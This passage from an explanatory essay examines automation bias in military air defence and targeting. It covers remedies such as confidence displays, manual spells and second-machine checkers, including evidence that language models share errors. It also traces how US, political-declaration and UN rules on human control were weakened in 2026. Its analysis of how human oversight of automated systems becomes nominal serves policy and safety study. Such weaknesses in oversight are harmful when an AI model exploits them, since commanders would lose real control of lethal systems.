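Even a machine that is usually right can show when its output is uncertain. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. This second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, was more likely to reverse a response that was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

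In 2009, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands found a similar benefit in a simulated infantry task, where an aid identified friendly soldiers and marked everyone else "unknown". Participants relied on the "unknown" signal more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was. This is encouraging for combat identification, but shooting at figures on a screen is very different from real combat.

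A crew can read a confidence display at a glance, so they could use it even during a raid. However, the confidence estimate comes from the same machine that made the classification. A classifier that mistakes a Tornado for a missile because its criteria are too broad may still report full confidence, and an enemy who can forge a convincing signal can also make the machine report high confidence in it. It may be more useful to show the state of the inputs, for example by replacing "no friendly reply" with "identification equipment faulty", which is what the Gettysburg's crew needed to know.

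Explaining why an automated aid might err can reassure people as much as explaining its advice, and so can lead them to rely on it too much. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students used an aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of Fort Sill, an American army post. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted even reliable aids. Learning why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

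### Handing the task back

Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a remedy for complacency in 1996, using the same kind of flight simulation as in the 1993 experiment. Participants monitored an automated engine display over three half-hour sessions while doing two manual tasks. In the middle of the second session, some had to run the engine task themselves for ten minutes. Until then, all the groups had been poor at catching failures. Afterwards, those who had taken over caught significantly more failures than the others, and the improvement lasted through the remaining periods of automatic control.

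A ten-minute spell of manual control worked about as well when only the poor monitors had to take over, which would save time for the others. Ten minutes is 11 per cent of a 90-minute watch, and performance on the task may suffer while a person does it. A battery crew could classify tracks by hand in a quiet hour, provided that somebody could restore the automation as soon as a raid began. The method might also slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, although one ten-minute spell cannot show this.

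| Remedy | Participants in the main tests | Cost in time | Use by a missile crew during a raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with failures | Engineering students | Training hours, then more checking | Takes place beforehand |
| Accountability for accuracy | Students and airline pilots | More checking and a later review | Might cause hesitation |
| Second person | Students and airline pilots | Up to twice the staff hours | Only with separate evidence already at hand |
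| Judging first | Online volunteers and veterinary radiologists | None found among the radiologists | Usually too slow |
| Confidence display | Instructor pilots | A glance | Practical |
| Handing the task back | Volunteers in a flight simulation | 10 minutes in 90 | Unsafe |

The main tests of these remedies used civilians. The closest evidence from serving personnel is the effect of extra detail in the Israeli targeting experiment, which does not show that anyone caught more errors. Armed forces that adopt these remedies are assuming that civilian findings apply to the military, the same assumption that made the original findings uncertain.

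### A second machine as checker

A machine does not get bored, so it seems a natural choice to check another machine. It helps only if it gets different things wrong. Suppose that a share *s* of the first machine's errors have a cause that also fools the checker, and that the checker misses a share *e* of the rest. It will miss

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *e*

of the errors altogether. If the first machine mislabels 100 tracks out of 10,000 and *e* is 5 per cent, a fully independent checker lets five errors through. If half of the errors have a shared cause, it lets about 53 through. If all of them do, it catches nothing.

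Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. In an experiment published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, 27 programmers each wrote a program from the same specification, working separately. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. At least two programs failed together in 1,255 of a million test cases, far more than would be expected if the failures were independent, and in a few cases eight failed at once. The programmers had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

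AI models can also share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A command that buys a second model to check the first may therefore get much less protection than it would expect from the models' separate scores.

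Checking intelligence against separate evidence matters more than checking it with separate software, since a second program reading the same database would have repeated the mistake at Minab. US Central Command's wider use of AI to verify intelligence will help to the extent that the AI draws on other sources.

Even an independent checker creates work for people. If the checker above also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 correct labels as wrong, it produces 495 false alarms along with 95 justified ones. Only about 16 per cent of its alarms are right, and a busy crew may learn to dismiss them. People may also look less carefully because they know a machine has already checked. In a 2023 experiment by Dietlind Cymek and colleagues, 42 people inspected pictures of circuit boards, and half believed a robot had already inspected them. Of five defects that the robot had missed, people working alone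 caught 4.2 on average, and those working with the robot caught 3.3.

### The American directive

Governments have also written rules about human control, but with much less detail about how people behave. The US rule, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon deliberately left "appropriate" undefined because the right level differs between a ship's gun and a slow drone.

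The directive has firmer requirements for testing. Developers must test a weapon realistically, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and see its status. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This approval is not required for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, even though operators have the least time to judge in such attacks. These weapons must still pass the tests.

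This text may soon change. According to a Washington Post account relayed by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September.

### The declaration and the United Nations draft

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of voluntary commitments that the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the November text, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The commitment covers decision-support software such as Maven as well as weapons. A state could meet it with a lecture, but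 the 2001 experiment with airline crews suggests that a lecture may have no effect.

The United Nations text comes from a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". An earlier draft used "detect, correct or mitigate" in relation to bias, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The change removed "detect", the word that suggested measurement, since a state has to look for a bias to detect it, although "prevent" sounds more ambitious.

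Under the same draft, states would have tested weapons in realistic simulations, trained operators and provided understandable controls. They would also have limited the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. An inspector could check whether a particular operation stayed within those limits, although the draft let each state set the values.

The UN text is narrower in scope than the declaration, covering only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the evening before the experts adopted their report that whether a system meets this description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A missile battery with an automatic mode would therefore probably be covered, but software that only recommends targets to a person would not. The text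 would not have applied to the officers who approved Lavender's or Maven's proposals, although automation bias is most likely in that kind of work.

### How the text lost detail in 2026

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts finished its work in the first week of September 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged the group to keep the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It argued that requirements for testing and reliability are essential for meaningful human control.

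The text became softer during the final week. December's draft would have had states ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limits "are understood". In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that understanding is hard to ensure, and that the new wording would ensure only that it is possible. An operator can fail an examination on what a weapon does, so the older wording is testable. A breach of the new wording is much harder to prove, because it means showing that nobody could have understood the weapon.

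According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others then secured the removal of the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relays Washington Post reporting, adds that a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets was removed.

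The clause on automation bias was still in the draft during the session, since one delegation told the United Nations meeting that it valued the provision. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause among the deletions, so it probably survived.

States also interpret their agreement differently. Turkey stated for the record that human control does not mean constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that each state should choose its own methods of control. If states may do so without having to report how well those methods work, two armies could both comply even if one army's crew checked every label and the other's approved them all without checking.

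That review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia objected. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, a decision the member states postponed until the drafting is finished. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that "negotiate" became "elaborate" at about 3:30 a.m., after Russia rejected "negotiate". The same round of changes removed the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

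| Rule | Status in December 2026 | On reliance | Detection rate or minimum review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon; update ordered in June | Appropriate human judgement, realistic tests, clear controls | None |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Training to reduce automation bias | None |
| UN experts' text | Not binding; further drafting until 2028 | Human control and judgement; probably a clause on automation bias | None |

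### The case that control is already hollow

International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that rules of this kind come too late for air defence. They studied 28 air-defence systems and several disasters, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. In their view, a person has meaningful control of a specific attack only if they understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and have the ability and time to question the machine. Decades of automation have weakened all three while leaving a person formally in charge. They also fear that states now accept this arrangement and that it will become the standard for newer weapons.

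Bode and Watts's evidence is stronger on how control can fail than on how often it does, because a set of disasters leaves out the crews who correctly refused to fire. The Vincennes also fits their argument badly, since its crew erred by ignoring correct data from the machine. But Hawley reached much the same conclusion about crews without adequate training, and the Patriot cases show what Bode and Watts need to show, that crews can give formal approval without having real control.

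The reply, which builds on Kahn's argument about military training and testing, is that armed forces can restore what automation has taken away, though each of Bode and Watts's conditions needs a different remedy. Training can teach a crew how its system chooses targets and where it goes wrong. Knowledge of the situation depends more on working radios and identification equipment, which the battery in Kuwait lacked. Crews need both practice and time to question the system, and training cannot give them more time when a ballistic missile is seconds away.

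Bode and Watts are therefore probably right about the fastest engagements, where pressing a button adds little judgement. A commander can still exercise real control earlier, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode. The commander may have minutes or hours at that point to check how many friendly aircraft are nearby and whether the identification equipment works. Kahn's reply is more convincing for slower decisions, such as approving a fixed target, where people have time and could learn to use it.

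### Putting a number on oversight

An armed force could test whether a unit's control over an automated system is only nominal by inserting wrong recommendations into a realistic exercise and checking whether the crew rejects them at a higher rate than correct ones.

A rule could set a minimum share of wrong labels that crews must catch. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews catch at least 90 per cent, testers would need 29 planted errors with none missed, or 46 with one missed. A single crew given that many would realise it was being tested, so testers would have to spread the errors over many crews and days. The rule would also need to limit the share of correct recommendations that crews reject.

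A minimum review time is easier to enforce because software can log it, and it would have exposed 20-second approvals like those Israeli officers described. But it measures less, because a reviewer can let the time pass without looking at anything useful. In a missile battery, the delay from a fixed minimum could also be fatal.

Civil regulators already use specific response times and fixed procedures for human oversight. Under American guidance on testing autopilots, an aircraft in cruise must remain recoverable if the pilot starts to respond three seconds after recognising a malfunction. The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, generally requires two people to verify a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it. The experiments with crews suggest that separate verification is the important part of that rule.

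A ministry could require each weapons programme to set its own minimum detection rate before deployment, test real crews against it and report the results to somebody with the power to withdraw the weapon. This would allow for the differences between weapons and missions, which are the best objection to a single military figure. A rate that is easy for a targeting cell might be impossible for a ship under attack. Governments would also be reluctant to publish figures that could show an enemy which crews are easiest to deceive, but that would not prevent a ministry from imposing the requirement. The Pentagon could add such a requirement to its revised directive without waiting for the talks in Geneva.
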